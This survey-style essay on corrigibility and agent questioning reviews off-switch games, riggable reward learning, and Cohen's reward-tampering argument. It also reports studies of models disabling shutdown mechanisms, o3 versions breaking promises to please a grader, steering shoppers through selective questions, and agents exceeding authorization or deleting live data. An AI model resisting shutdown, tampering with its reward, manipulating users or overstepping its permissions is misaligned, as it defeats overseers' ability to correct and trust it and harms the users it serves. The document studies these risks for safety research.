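A robot can also think a person is mistaken when she isn't. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (December 2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon studied a robot that learns from a person's choices and then decides whether to defer to her. They confirmed that if the person sometimes errs, the robot will defer only if it keeps track of its uncertainty. In 1,000 simulated cases, a robot that used a single best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred.

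Their newer result concerns incomplete preferences. A person's preferences are incomplete if she considers neither of two options better, but does not consider them equally good either. Suppose an employee handles refund requests and cares about both the company's money and its customers' goodwill. An immediate refund is better for goodwill, and asking the customer to return the product first is better for the money. If she has to choose between them repeatedly, she may pick the refund one day and the return the next. A robot that assumes she has a single scale of value will treat this as inconsistency and, if it is certain of its estimate, will stop deferring to her.

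Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that two options are incomparable, and having the robot learn a separate scale for each value. They prove that deferring to a rational human is then never dominated, meaning that neither acting nor doing nothing is clearly better. This removes one bad reason for overriding people, but the guarantee is weak, because an option that isn't dominated is permissible but not necessarily best. If the human makes mistakes and the robot is certain, deferring is still always dominated. The proofs also assume that the human and the robot both know the robot's prior, so they don't resolve Carey's objection.

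One proposed rule for shutdown doesn't depend on uncertainty. Suppose a robot gets a bonus of 100 for obeying a shutdown order and 30 for each task it completes. It will obey if it has three tasks left, but not if it has four, since those are worth 120. No finite bonus is large enough for every number of tasks. The rule therefore ranks obedience above all tasks, so the robot compares its options by obedience first and considers tasks only to break ties. If the human wants it to stay on, staying on ranks first, so it has no reason to cause its own shutdown.

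Absolute priorities can be impractical. A robot with an absolute rule against killing could never drive a car to fetch coffee, because every journey carries some risk of killing someone. Benavoli and colleagues think shutdown is an easier case because the order to shut down is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, as a pilot stays ready to take over from the autopilot. But they have not shown how to build such a priority into a real AI system, or ruled out that an agent planning over time would find ways to influence whether anyone gives the order.

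*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks five objectives for an agent, from highest priority to lowest: defer to people, preserve their access to the switch, tell the truth, have little impact on its surroundings, and do the task. The second addresses Carey's example of an agent that takes a route where nobody can stop it. Nayebi also proves that no single reward can meet all the usual conditions for corrigibility across a broad class of environments, including ones where the agent can tamper with its own reward.

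Both proposals take shutdown out of the calculation that makes a confident agent stop deferring. The agent must still recognise a shutdown order and what would block it, but this is less to get right than a full model of human preferences.

### Redirecting a confident robot

Another proposal keeps the agent's uncertainty but makes the agent easier for people to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac showed with their block-building game that a person can correct a robot with a single move if the robot reads that move as a signal. Their July 2026 paper proves that this works in any game that meets two conditions.

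One round of reasoning about each other gives the human and the robot the best possible pair of strategies for the whole game if two conditions hold. First, each goal must have a move that only a person with that goal would choose, once people take account of how the robot will respond. Second, that move must not set back the task. Computing the strategies takes time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of moves open to each player.

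The result holds for any initial belief that gives the true goal some probability, but it assumes that the human is almost perfectly rational. Suppose the robot starts 99% sure of the wrong shape. With the settings from the paper's example, a person who did want that shape would lose less than 2% of the reward for placing a single block by making the move that signals the other shape. An ordinary person would often miss so small a difference, so the robot could not be sure that the signal was deliberate.

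Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a robot "corrigible" if a person can steer it to any goal on its list, even if they can't shut it down. With this method, Alexander's AI might learn from a single action that people want red paperclips, but it still couldn't learn that they want neither paperclips nor staples.

### What would settle the dispute

Nobody has yet analysed a game that includes everything the two sides disagree about: a human who makes mistakes and takes time to answer, an agent that can learn from other sources, many rounds of play, and a true objective that is missing from the agent's list of possible objectives. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a forerunner of the work on incomplete preferences, leaves open what happens when the game is repeated and whether designers can choose priors that favour deferring. A proof that some practical learning rule keeps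 an agent deferential in the larger game would answer Yudkowsky. If no such rule exists, designers will need a separate mechanism for shutdown.

Researchers could test the same point in an experiment. They could give an agent 20 candidate objectives, simulate a human whose objective is not among them, and let the agent learn until its beliefs stop changing. The human would then order it to stop. If the agent detected that none of its candidates explained the human's behaviour well, and deferred for that reason, Russell's confidence would look justified. If it settled on the closest candidate and ignored the order, Carey's examples would look typical.

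Tests on language models do not yet provide this evidence. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment in which Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. This shows that an AI system may resist shutdown. But these models were not designed to keep an explicit belief about what people want, so the experiment does not show whether such a belief would have made them defer.

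Designers can treat questions and shutdown differently without first settling whether the incentive to ask and defer lasts. An assistant that has learned which currency its user wants in reports should stop asking about it, and if it is wrong, the user can correct the next report. But it should stay willing to shut down even as it grows more confident. An agent with a sign error in its objective may be as confident as one without, so an agent's confidence is a poor guide to whether it should obey.

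## Whether the answers can be trusted

An agent can keep asking questions and still learn the wrong objective, because it may be able to influence the answers. For example, if an assistant's objective is whatever its user says, and it scores higher on easy requests, it does best by asking in the way most likely to get an easy request. People can also mislead an honest agent without meaning to. They may misunderstand the question or not know what they want, and the conversation may change their minds.

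### The child who chooses which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the incentive with a child deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. If the parent says "banker", the child's objective is to become a banker, which will earn a reward of 10. If the parent says "doctor", the objective is to become a doctor, which will earn only 1 because it is harder. The child wants as much reward as possible under whichever objective it ends up with.

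Whether the child can exploit this depends on what it believes about its parents.

| What the child believes | Chance the mother says "banker" | Chance the father says "banker" | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
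| The parents agree, and both answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |

A learning process is riggable if the agent's choice of actions can change which objective it expects to learn. For example, suppose a child will pursue whichever career a parent recommends, and knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor". The child can then choose its own career by choosing which parent to ask, and if it prefers banking, it will ask its mother.

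A process is unriggable if the average of the objectives the agent might learn, weighted by their probabilities, is the same whatever it does. It is uninfluenceable if the objective depends only on facts that the agent's actions cannot change. In symbols, an uninfluenceable process satisfies

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h),

where R is a reward function, h is everything the agent has done and observed, and the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The agent's actions can tell it which environment it is in, but they don't affect which reward function goes with that environment. If the parents always agree, for example, either answer simply tells the child which kind of family it has.

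Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. If each parent independently has a 50% chance of saying "banker", the child cannot improve its odds of hearing that answer by choosing whom to ask. But in a family where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the outcome still depends on whom the child asks, and no fact about the family settles which career is right.

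Suppose a coin flip decides which colour an agent will play in a game of chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own colour wins. Before the flip, it can choose to swap the rewards, so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins instead. The process is unriggable, because the agent's objective has a 50% chance of being a win for white whether or not it makes the swap. But the agent will make the swap, because losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one.

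### A pointless question and an avoided one

Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a small grid world. Money lies one square north of the agent's starting square and a stethoscope one square south. The agent's father is one square west and its mother two squares east. The money is worth 10 under the banker objective, and the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor objective. Each move subtracts 0.1 under either objective. The agent adopts the objective named by the first parent it reaches. If it asks neither parent, it weights the two objectives equally.

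A second agent treats whatever the mother would say as correct, whether or not it has asked her. The table scores both agents by the mother's answer.

| What the agent believes | What the standard agent does | Its reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother would say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both would say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
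| Parents answer independently | Asks the father and obeys him | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, answer unknown | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent already knows that its mother would say "banker". But its learning rule counts only answers it has heard, so it walks two squares east, hears the answer, walks back and goes north to the money. This takes five moves, while the second agent goes straight north in one. The detour loses 0.4 reward under both the banker and doctor objectives, so neither justifies it. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never gives up reward under every candidate objective at once.

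The second case is more worrying, because the agent avoids asking a useful question. If it asked either parent, its objective would become "doctor", and it could earn at most 0.7. If it doesn't ask, it can take the money and credit itself with half of 10, minus 0.1 for the move, or 4.9. The proof that free information cannot hurt an ideal agent doesn't apply here, because it assumes that asking leaves the payoffs unchanged, and this agent's payoffs depend on the answer it gets.

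In the third case, the agent asks its father only because he is closer. It scores low partly because the researchers chose to treat the mother as the authority. If they had chosen the father, the standard agent would have looked sensible.

### Asking what the answer would have been

The second agent uses a remedy based on counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an envelope containing a description of the agent's reward. The agent cannot influence its objective if it is told to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago, but if it is told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own reward and put it inside. The remedy is to tell the agent to maximise the reward that *would* have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had switched the agent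 on. The agent can still write its own note, but that note is not evidence of what people would have written if the agent had stayed off.

In general, a designer picks a default course of action, and the agent's objective is whatever it would have learned by following that course. In the grid world, the default is to walk straight to the mother. The agent doesn't have to follow the default, and will ask her only if it doesn't already know what she would say.

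This makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but it is hard to set up. The default determines whose answer counts, so a bad default gives a bad objective. The agent must work out what people would have said in a situation that never occurred. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that somebody has to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" for the agent. They add that if people can modify the learning process while the agent is running, the process will almost certainly be riggable. Designers would therefore have to get much of it right in advance, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to correct the agent later.

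The assistance game removes the incentive in a similar way, because nothing the robot does can change the human's objective. If the robot knows that a leading question would get the answer "banker" from anybody, it learns nothing from that answer and has no reason to ask. This protection depends on the robot understanding why people answer as they do, because a robot that doesn't realise its question is leading will take the answer at face value.

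### Truthful answers to a selective question

An agent can also steer the result even when the person answers truthfully. Suppose headphones A have much better sound, headphones B are much more comfortable, and both have the same battery life. A shopping assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who gives sound 68% of the weight, comfort 22% and battery life 10% truthfully answers "comfort", and the assistant recommends B. On a scale from 0 to 1, B is worth about 0.52 to this shopper and A is worth 0.76.

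*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) simulated 40 shopping cases, each with two products, one of them sponsored. In each case, a language model wrote one question, a simulated shopper answered it honestly, and a separate recommender chose a product without knowing which was sponsored. With neutral questions, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time. When the language model was told to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's, the figure rose to 70%. This left 12 of the 40 shoppers worse off and none better off.

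A reviewer who checks only whether the recommendation fits the shopper's answer could miss the problem. Another language model reviewed 20 of the steered conversations and rated every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer, but it also flagged that the questions had left out an important trade-off. Adding a neutral question whenever the first answer left too much doubt removed almost all the harm. Asking the neutral question from the start worked just as well and took less of the shopper's time.

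The study shows that the choice of question alone can change the outcome, but it doesn't show that shopping assistants choose questions to do this. When Li told the question writer only that the platform would benefit from one product and that it should remain helpful, no choices changed. Li got the harmful questions by explicitly telling the question writer to omit something important.

### People who cannot answer yet

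Even a neutral question assumes that the person has a preference to report. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. Each person saw questions about ten features, such as price, neckline and material, and could answer or ask for examples or an explanation. Nobody answered all ten unaided, and 44% needed examples for some features and explanations for others.

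People could state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for explanations. An agent that gets a vague reply should therefore often show the person some options or explain what is at stake before it asks again. The experiment didn't test whether people would have stuck to the preferences they formed this way. Examples and explanations also give an agent more chances to steer the person, because someone who has just learned what lyocell is will probably judge it by what the agent said about it.

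Saracay and colleagues also built a benchmark with simulated shoppers who must learn about a feature before they can have a view on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when given all the shopper's preferences at the start. When it had to help the shopper work them out over five turns, the shopper ended up with the right item 27.6% of the time. Sometimes the right item was among the recommendations, but the shopper had not learned enough to recognise it.

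People who do know what they like may still describe it badly. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) reports an experiment in which people's choices conveyed their preferences better than the prompts they wrote, and as few as two choices had as much predictive value as a prompt. Participants often misjudged which method worked better and picked the less accurate one. An agent may therefore learn more by asking its user to choose between options than by asking for a description, even if the user would rather write one.

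Sometimes the person knows what they want but lacks the facts to answer. The human in the partially observable off-switch game couldn't tell which kind of code the assistant was about to run, so even a rational answer could be wrong. Asking such a person again doesn't help. Suppose an agent thinks its user is equally likely to want either of two options, and believes that each answer is right 80% of the time. If it asks three times, gets the same answer each time and treats any errors as independent, it will be 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³), or about 98%, sure. But if a single misunderstanding would produce the same wrong answer every time, the second and third answers give it no new information, so it should still be only 80% sure. It would do better to find out what the user believes about the two options.

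### Preferences that change during the conversation

A conversation can also change what people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent e-book readers each pick a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

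| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot listed them first, described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid its intent | 40.7% |

Only 22.3% of people in the ordinary persuasion group reported noticing any bias, and 14.6% did when the chatbot hid its intent. The labels had no statistically significant effect on what people chose.

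The evidence is less clear on whether the chatbot made people choose something they didn't want. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else. When they learned about the sponsorship, the share keeping their books fell by about five percentage points. So most of the persuaded readers who had kept their books were still content with them, perhaps because many books in a large catalogue would have suited them equally well. An assistant would still often be wrong to treat the final choice as proof of what its user had wanted all along, because a different conversation would have produced a different choice.

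Preferences can also shift without anyone trying to sell something. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a 28-day experiment in which people talked regularly with an AI. Among those assigned to talk about personal matters, the share who would rather discuss personal issues with an AI than with a human rose from 31.6% to 43.2%. Among those assigned to non-personal topics, it fell from 20.2% to 19.0%. People may have discovered that they liked these conversations, but an agent scored on satisfying its users' latest preferences would benefit from the shift whether or not it was good for them. Its designers have to decide whether the objective is what users wanted before the conversations began or afterward.

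Answering questions can even make people less careful about the recommendation that follows. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation, and the other half got each recommendation straight away. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke one of the task's stated requirements.

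| Measure | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Sound recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People were particularly likely to miss a mistake close to something they had discussed. For example, the assistant might ask whether they wanted to install a lock themselves, then recommend a self-installed lock that would take two weeks to arrive when they needed it within a week. After the assistant asked questions, people accepted 60% of recommendations with a flaw in a part they had discussed, compared with 43% of those with a flaw elsewhere.

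Some of the extra acceptance was probably deserved, because the recommendations used people's answers and so suited them better. The study's design cannot separate this effect from the effect of feeling understood. An agent should not treat a lack of objections after a clarifying question as strong evidence that it got everything right. Asking first and being corrected afterwards are not fully independent safeguards, because a good question can weaken the later check.

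### Testing what the reward measures

An agent may also be unsure what its reward is evidence of. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent might try to find out by interfering with the reward. In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument by imagining a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward.

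Two explanations fit everything the agent has seen. The reward may be the number on the box, as the designers intend, or the number the camera sees. The agent can test this by holding paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, which rules out the intended explanation. The agent's best plan is then to control what the camera sees and stop anyone from interfering.

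Unlike the child with two parents, who exploits a rule that lets the answer define the child's objective, this agent is honestly investigating a fact, and its experiment gives a correct result. The value-of-information rule that an agent uses to decide when to ask a question can also lead it to run this test. Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps left and earns 0.6 per step by serving people, but would earn 1 per step by controlling the camera if the camera is what counts. If it thinks there is a 10% chance of that, the test is worth 0.1 × (1,000 − 600), or 40. At a chance of one in a million, the test is worth 0.0004. With five steps left and a 10% chance, it is worth 0.2.

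The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out thinking that the intended explanation is vastly more likely than the other.
4. Experiments are cheap compared with what it could gain.
5. Some course of action open to it would secure control of the reward.
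6. It can outmanoeuvre people who try to stop it, if winning is possible.

Cohen accepts that several of these assumptions can fail. For a chess program, the hypothesis "I get a reward for winning" is far simpler than one about a computer on Earth whose result it could tamper with, so the third assumption would not hold. An agent that plans only for the next hour has little time to benefit from an experiment, which weakens the fourth. Designers could also seal the agent in a room with the person who gives the rewards, and end its task before that person leaves, so that its actions cannot affect the outside world within its time horizon. Cohen tried to break the second assumption with the pessimistic agent that hands over to a mentor. He thinks ordinary progress in AI is likely to satisfy that assumption unless designers make a special effort to prevent it.

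In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that we should not expect common training methods to produce reward optimisers, which he defines as agents that reliably prefer getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. Such an agent would rather be rewarded for eating pizza without eating any than eat pizza without being rewarded. He reasons that reward determines which behaviours training strengthens, but the agent need not come to pursue it. His argument covers methods such as PPO, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without giving it a model of the world to plan with.

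Cohen replies that the argument does not depend on the word "reward". An agent that has to handle unfamiliar tasks must treat some of its observations as evidence about its goal, as a player of a new video game watches the score. The agent could interfere with those observations even if nobody calls them reward. He also doubts that an agent could become far better than people at getting reward without in some sense trying to.

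Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this dispute in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They fine-tuned copies of several versions of OpenAI's o3, all from a training run without safety training, on invented documents. In one set of documents, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other set, these were reversed. The models then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had been taught that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had been taught that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

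Training can therefore make a model more responsive to what it believes its grader wants, even against its developers' wishes. This weakens the objection that trained agents do not pursue reward. But the models guessed at a grader's preferences and acted on them, which is much less than seizing control of the grader. The experiment supports the idea behind Cohen's first assumption more than it supports his fifth or sixth.

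Agents that learn from people's behaviour instead of a numerical reward face a similar ambiguity. A person's answer to a question may show what they want to happen in the world. But every answer also puts a human-like response into the machine, and an agent could conclude that this was the person's aim. It would then do best to take over the machine and keep such responses coming. Cohen thinks an agent might find this explanation less plausible than the corresponding one for rewards, and so have less reason to investigate it. Designers would find that hard to confirm by watching the agent, because it would behave much the same under either explanation until it had a chance to interfere.

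## Whether present AI agents ask at the right moments

In most AI agents in use today, a language model reads the conversation so far and either asks the user a question or carries on. Unlike REVOIR, it does not calculate the value of information. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that these agents do much better work when they get answers, but that most are bad at judging when they need one.

### Noticing that something is missing

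*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started with 500 reports of real software problems, each clear enough for an expert to solve the problem. GPT-4o rewrote each report as a vague summary that left out most of the code and error messages. The agent had to fix the program, and GPT-4o, given the full report, played the user.

When the agents had to ask questions, every model solved significantly more of the vague problems, with gains of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it got with full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own.

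The agents often didn't ask questions when asking was optional. In a second experiment, each agent received either the full report or the summary. A neutral prompt said the agent could ask if anything was unclear, and a stronger one said that questions were critical to success.

| Model | Vague reports with no question, neutral prompt | Clear reports with a needless question, neutral prompt | Vague reports with no question, strong prompt | Clear reports with a needless question, strong prompt |
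|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The strong prompt made Claude Sonnet 4 better at telling vague reports from clear ones. It made Llama ask about almost everything, and Qwen 3 Coder still asked no questions. Telling an agent to ask more may therefore not fix one that asks too little.

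The models also differed in what they asked. When required to ask questions, the Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and asked only for what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 got nearly as much information from four questions per problem as Qwen 3 Coder did from six. Deepseek-v2 often asked about code details that a user probably wouldn't know.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the summaries left out more than real vague reports usually do. Training can improve an agent's decisions about whether to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to make this decision, which asked a question on 85.6% of vague instructions. On a mixture of vague and complete instructions, it correctly decided whether to ask 83.95% of the time.

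An agent can also notice that it lacks information and act without asking for it. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), experimenters replaced the task description with a meaningless placeholder while agents were partway through household, science and shopping tasks. The agents were free to ask what the task was. In some responses, the agent acknowledged that the description was missing but still took another action.

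### Asking about facts that change the plan

Most requests leave out many facts, and only some of them matter. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell which missing facts matter. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, contains 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The agent gets a short request and incomplete records. An operator, played by a person or a language model, knows several facts about the day that the records lack.

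In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides with two vehicles. According to the records, vehicle 1 must be back by 11:40, but the operator knows that today's deadline is 10:00. The operator also knows that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. The first fact can change which plan is best, while the second sounds just as important but makes no difference to it. Tang and colleagues call a fact like the second a twin.

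An optimisation program calculates how much each fact matters. The loss ℓ(x; θ) of a plan x in situation θ is 1 if nobody could carry the plan out. Otherwise, it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. If θ₀ is the situation without the fact and θ₁ the situation with it, the fact is worth

Δ = minₓ max[ℓ(x; θ₀), ℓ(x; θ₁)].

This is minimax regret, the rule that Alice's assistant used to choose a flight, with each shortfall measured as a fraction of the best result. For an agent that knows only the records, Δ is 0.353 for vehicle 1's return time, so even the safest plan could turn out 35% worse than the best one. For vehicle 2's return time, Δ is 0.

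A fact can have a large effect on the outcome and still not be worth asking about. In a sweet-making task, today's price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe unchanged. Other facts matter only in combination. A 25-minute limit on each ride has a Δ of 0 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.141 for an agent that knows everything else. An agent that judges each question separately can therefore fail to ask about the limit.

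Tang and colleagues tested four models. When the agents received every fact at the start, 5% to 28% of their plans were impossible to carry out. When they had to ask for the facts, 58% to 98% of their initial plans were impossible to carry out.

| Model | Questions per task | Infeasible initial plans | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned | Infeasible final plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% | 42% |
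| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% | 44% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% | 58% |

GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions. The other three models learned 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of their irrelevant twins, so they only weakly favored facts that mattered. On 17 larger tasks, this preference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task on these and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

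The agents could have used their own optimisation program to choose better questions. Before asking about vehicle 1, an agent could have checked whether an earlier return for that vehicle would change its plan, and asked only if it would. Tang and colleagues suggest ranking possible questions in this way.

The operator in the test answers only questions about particular objects, so an agent that asks "Has anything changed today?" learns nothing. A real dispatcher would probably reply that vehicle 1 has to be back early, so the rates of infeasible plans may overstate how often these agents would fail alongside a helpful colleague. The comparison between relevant facts and twins is better evidence about the agents' judgement, because the same restriction on questions applied to both.

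The simulated operator in these tests imitated real people. Nineteen participants had played the operator in 79 sessions with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, covering 22 of the tasks. After a wrong plan, 43% of the participants' replies rejected it or hinted at the problem without giving the fact needed to correct it. An ordinary simulated operator left that fact out only 7% of the time, so testing with one can make correction look easier than it is.

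Even so, the agent recovered about as well with people as with the ordinary simulated operator. Its final plan was infeasible in 7.6% of sessions with people and 6.1% with the simulated operator. But the participants could see an automatic check of each plan against the true conditions, so they knew when to reject one. A dispatcher without that check might accept an infeasible plan and find out at 10:00 that a vehicle was missing.

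### Asking more when a mistake would do more damage

According to the value-of-information rule, an unsure agent with no safe fallback should ask more readily when a wrong guess would do more harm. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested whether coding agents do this on 69 routine software maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a service. They worded each task in 32 ways, varying how clearly the wording stated the action, how precisely it named the target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained test area or shared live systems. The agents could run commands without anyone's approval.

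The agents acted about as often when a mistake would spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). They asked more often when the target was unclear, for example when the instruction said "the old one" and several objects fitted. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, which is which object the user means, while greater danger doesn't point to any particular missing fact.

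People may not be very different, since participants in an experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues were only slightly more inclined to ask when the consequences were serious. But the agents also acted when they had little idea what the target was. Among runs where they acted, 9.6% hit a wrong target with the most precise wording and 75.1% with the vaguest. If an agent is wrong 75% of the time and a question takes two minutes, guessing makes sense only when a wrong guess takes less than about 2 minutes and 40 seconds to repair, and restoring a wrongly deleted branch can easily take longer.

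Across the five combinations of model and software that Ji and colleagues tested, agents changed the wrong object or did more than necessary in 27% to 46% of all runs, or 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted. Agents did worst on tasks involving shared mechanisms, such as web traffic routing, where a small change can affect many other things.

The agents all ran without the approval steps that many companies use, so these are not accident rates for ordinary work. But such accidents do happen, and Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at the software company PocketOS, where an agent reportedly working on a test environment deleted the live database and its backups.

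Whether an agent asks also depends on the software around the model. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's Codex, but in only 10.5% inside OpenCode, another coding tool. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model an explicit tool for it. Rates also varied by model, with Claude Haiku 4.5 asking in 38% to 45% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%.

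### When Claude Code stops to ask

Experiments can show whether a question was useful, but not how often agents ask in real work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it.

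Claude asks more often on complex tasks, which Anthropic takes as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. But complex tasks also contain more decisions, so an agent that asked at random points would probably ask more often on them too. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before it starts work, may also affect how often it asks.

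Claude classified the reasons for stopping, using samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by users. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To add missing context or correct a mistake | 32% |
| To collect test results or look into a problem | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
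| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were explicitly to clarify a request, although asking the user to choose between approaches can also settle what they want. When users interrupted to supply missing context, Claude may sometimes have needed to ask for it first, but at other times it may have had no reason to suspect what the user told it. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to work out whether an answer at that point would have changed the result, as Tang and colleagues did with their twins.

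The study also shows how people change the way they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Newer users let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session users did so in more than 40%. Over the same period, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. Approval fatigue could explain the drop in manual approval, but not the rise in interruptions.

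In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several paid plans. Auto mode's check for risky actions doesn't detect misunderstandings, so Claude still has to recognise when a request is unclear.

An agent that asked before every irreversible step might not have to ask often. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on Claude, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. However, Claude made this estimate from limited context, and an agent would still have to recognise irreversible actions before taking them.

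A question can also come too late to save much work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* reports 100 sessions per model on office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. A question halfway through isn't always late, because an agent may need to gather information before it knows what to ask. But if the agent has been working from a wrong guess since the start, it may have to redo half the job.

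### Acting beyond what the user allowed

An agent that knows exactly what its user wants may still need to ask whether it is allowed to take a particular step. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents take such steps without permission. They collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions and expanded them into 286 tasks. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent may read the forum, but the user hasn't authorised it to post there from their account.

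Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. Each model ran at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. Rates for individual combinations ranged from 10.5%, with GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6%, with GLM 5.3.

Zhang and colleagues go further than their experiment allows when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. The tasks came from known failures, many put the agent under some pressure to overstep, and nothing blocked the forbidden action. The rate in everyday use could be much lower.

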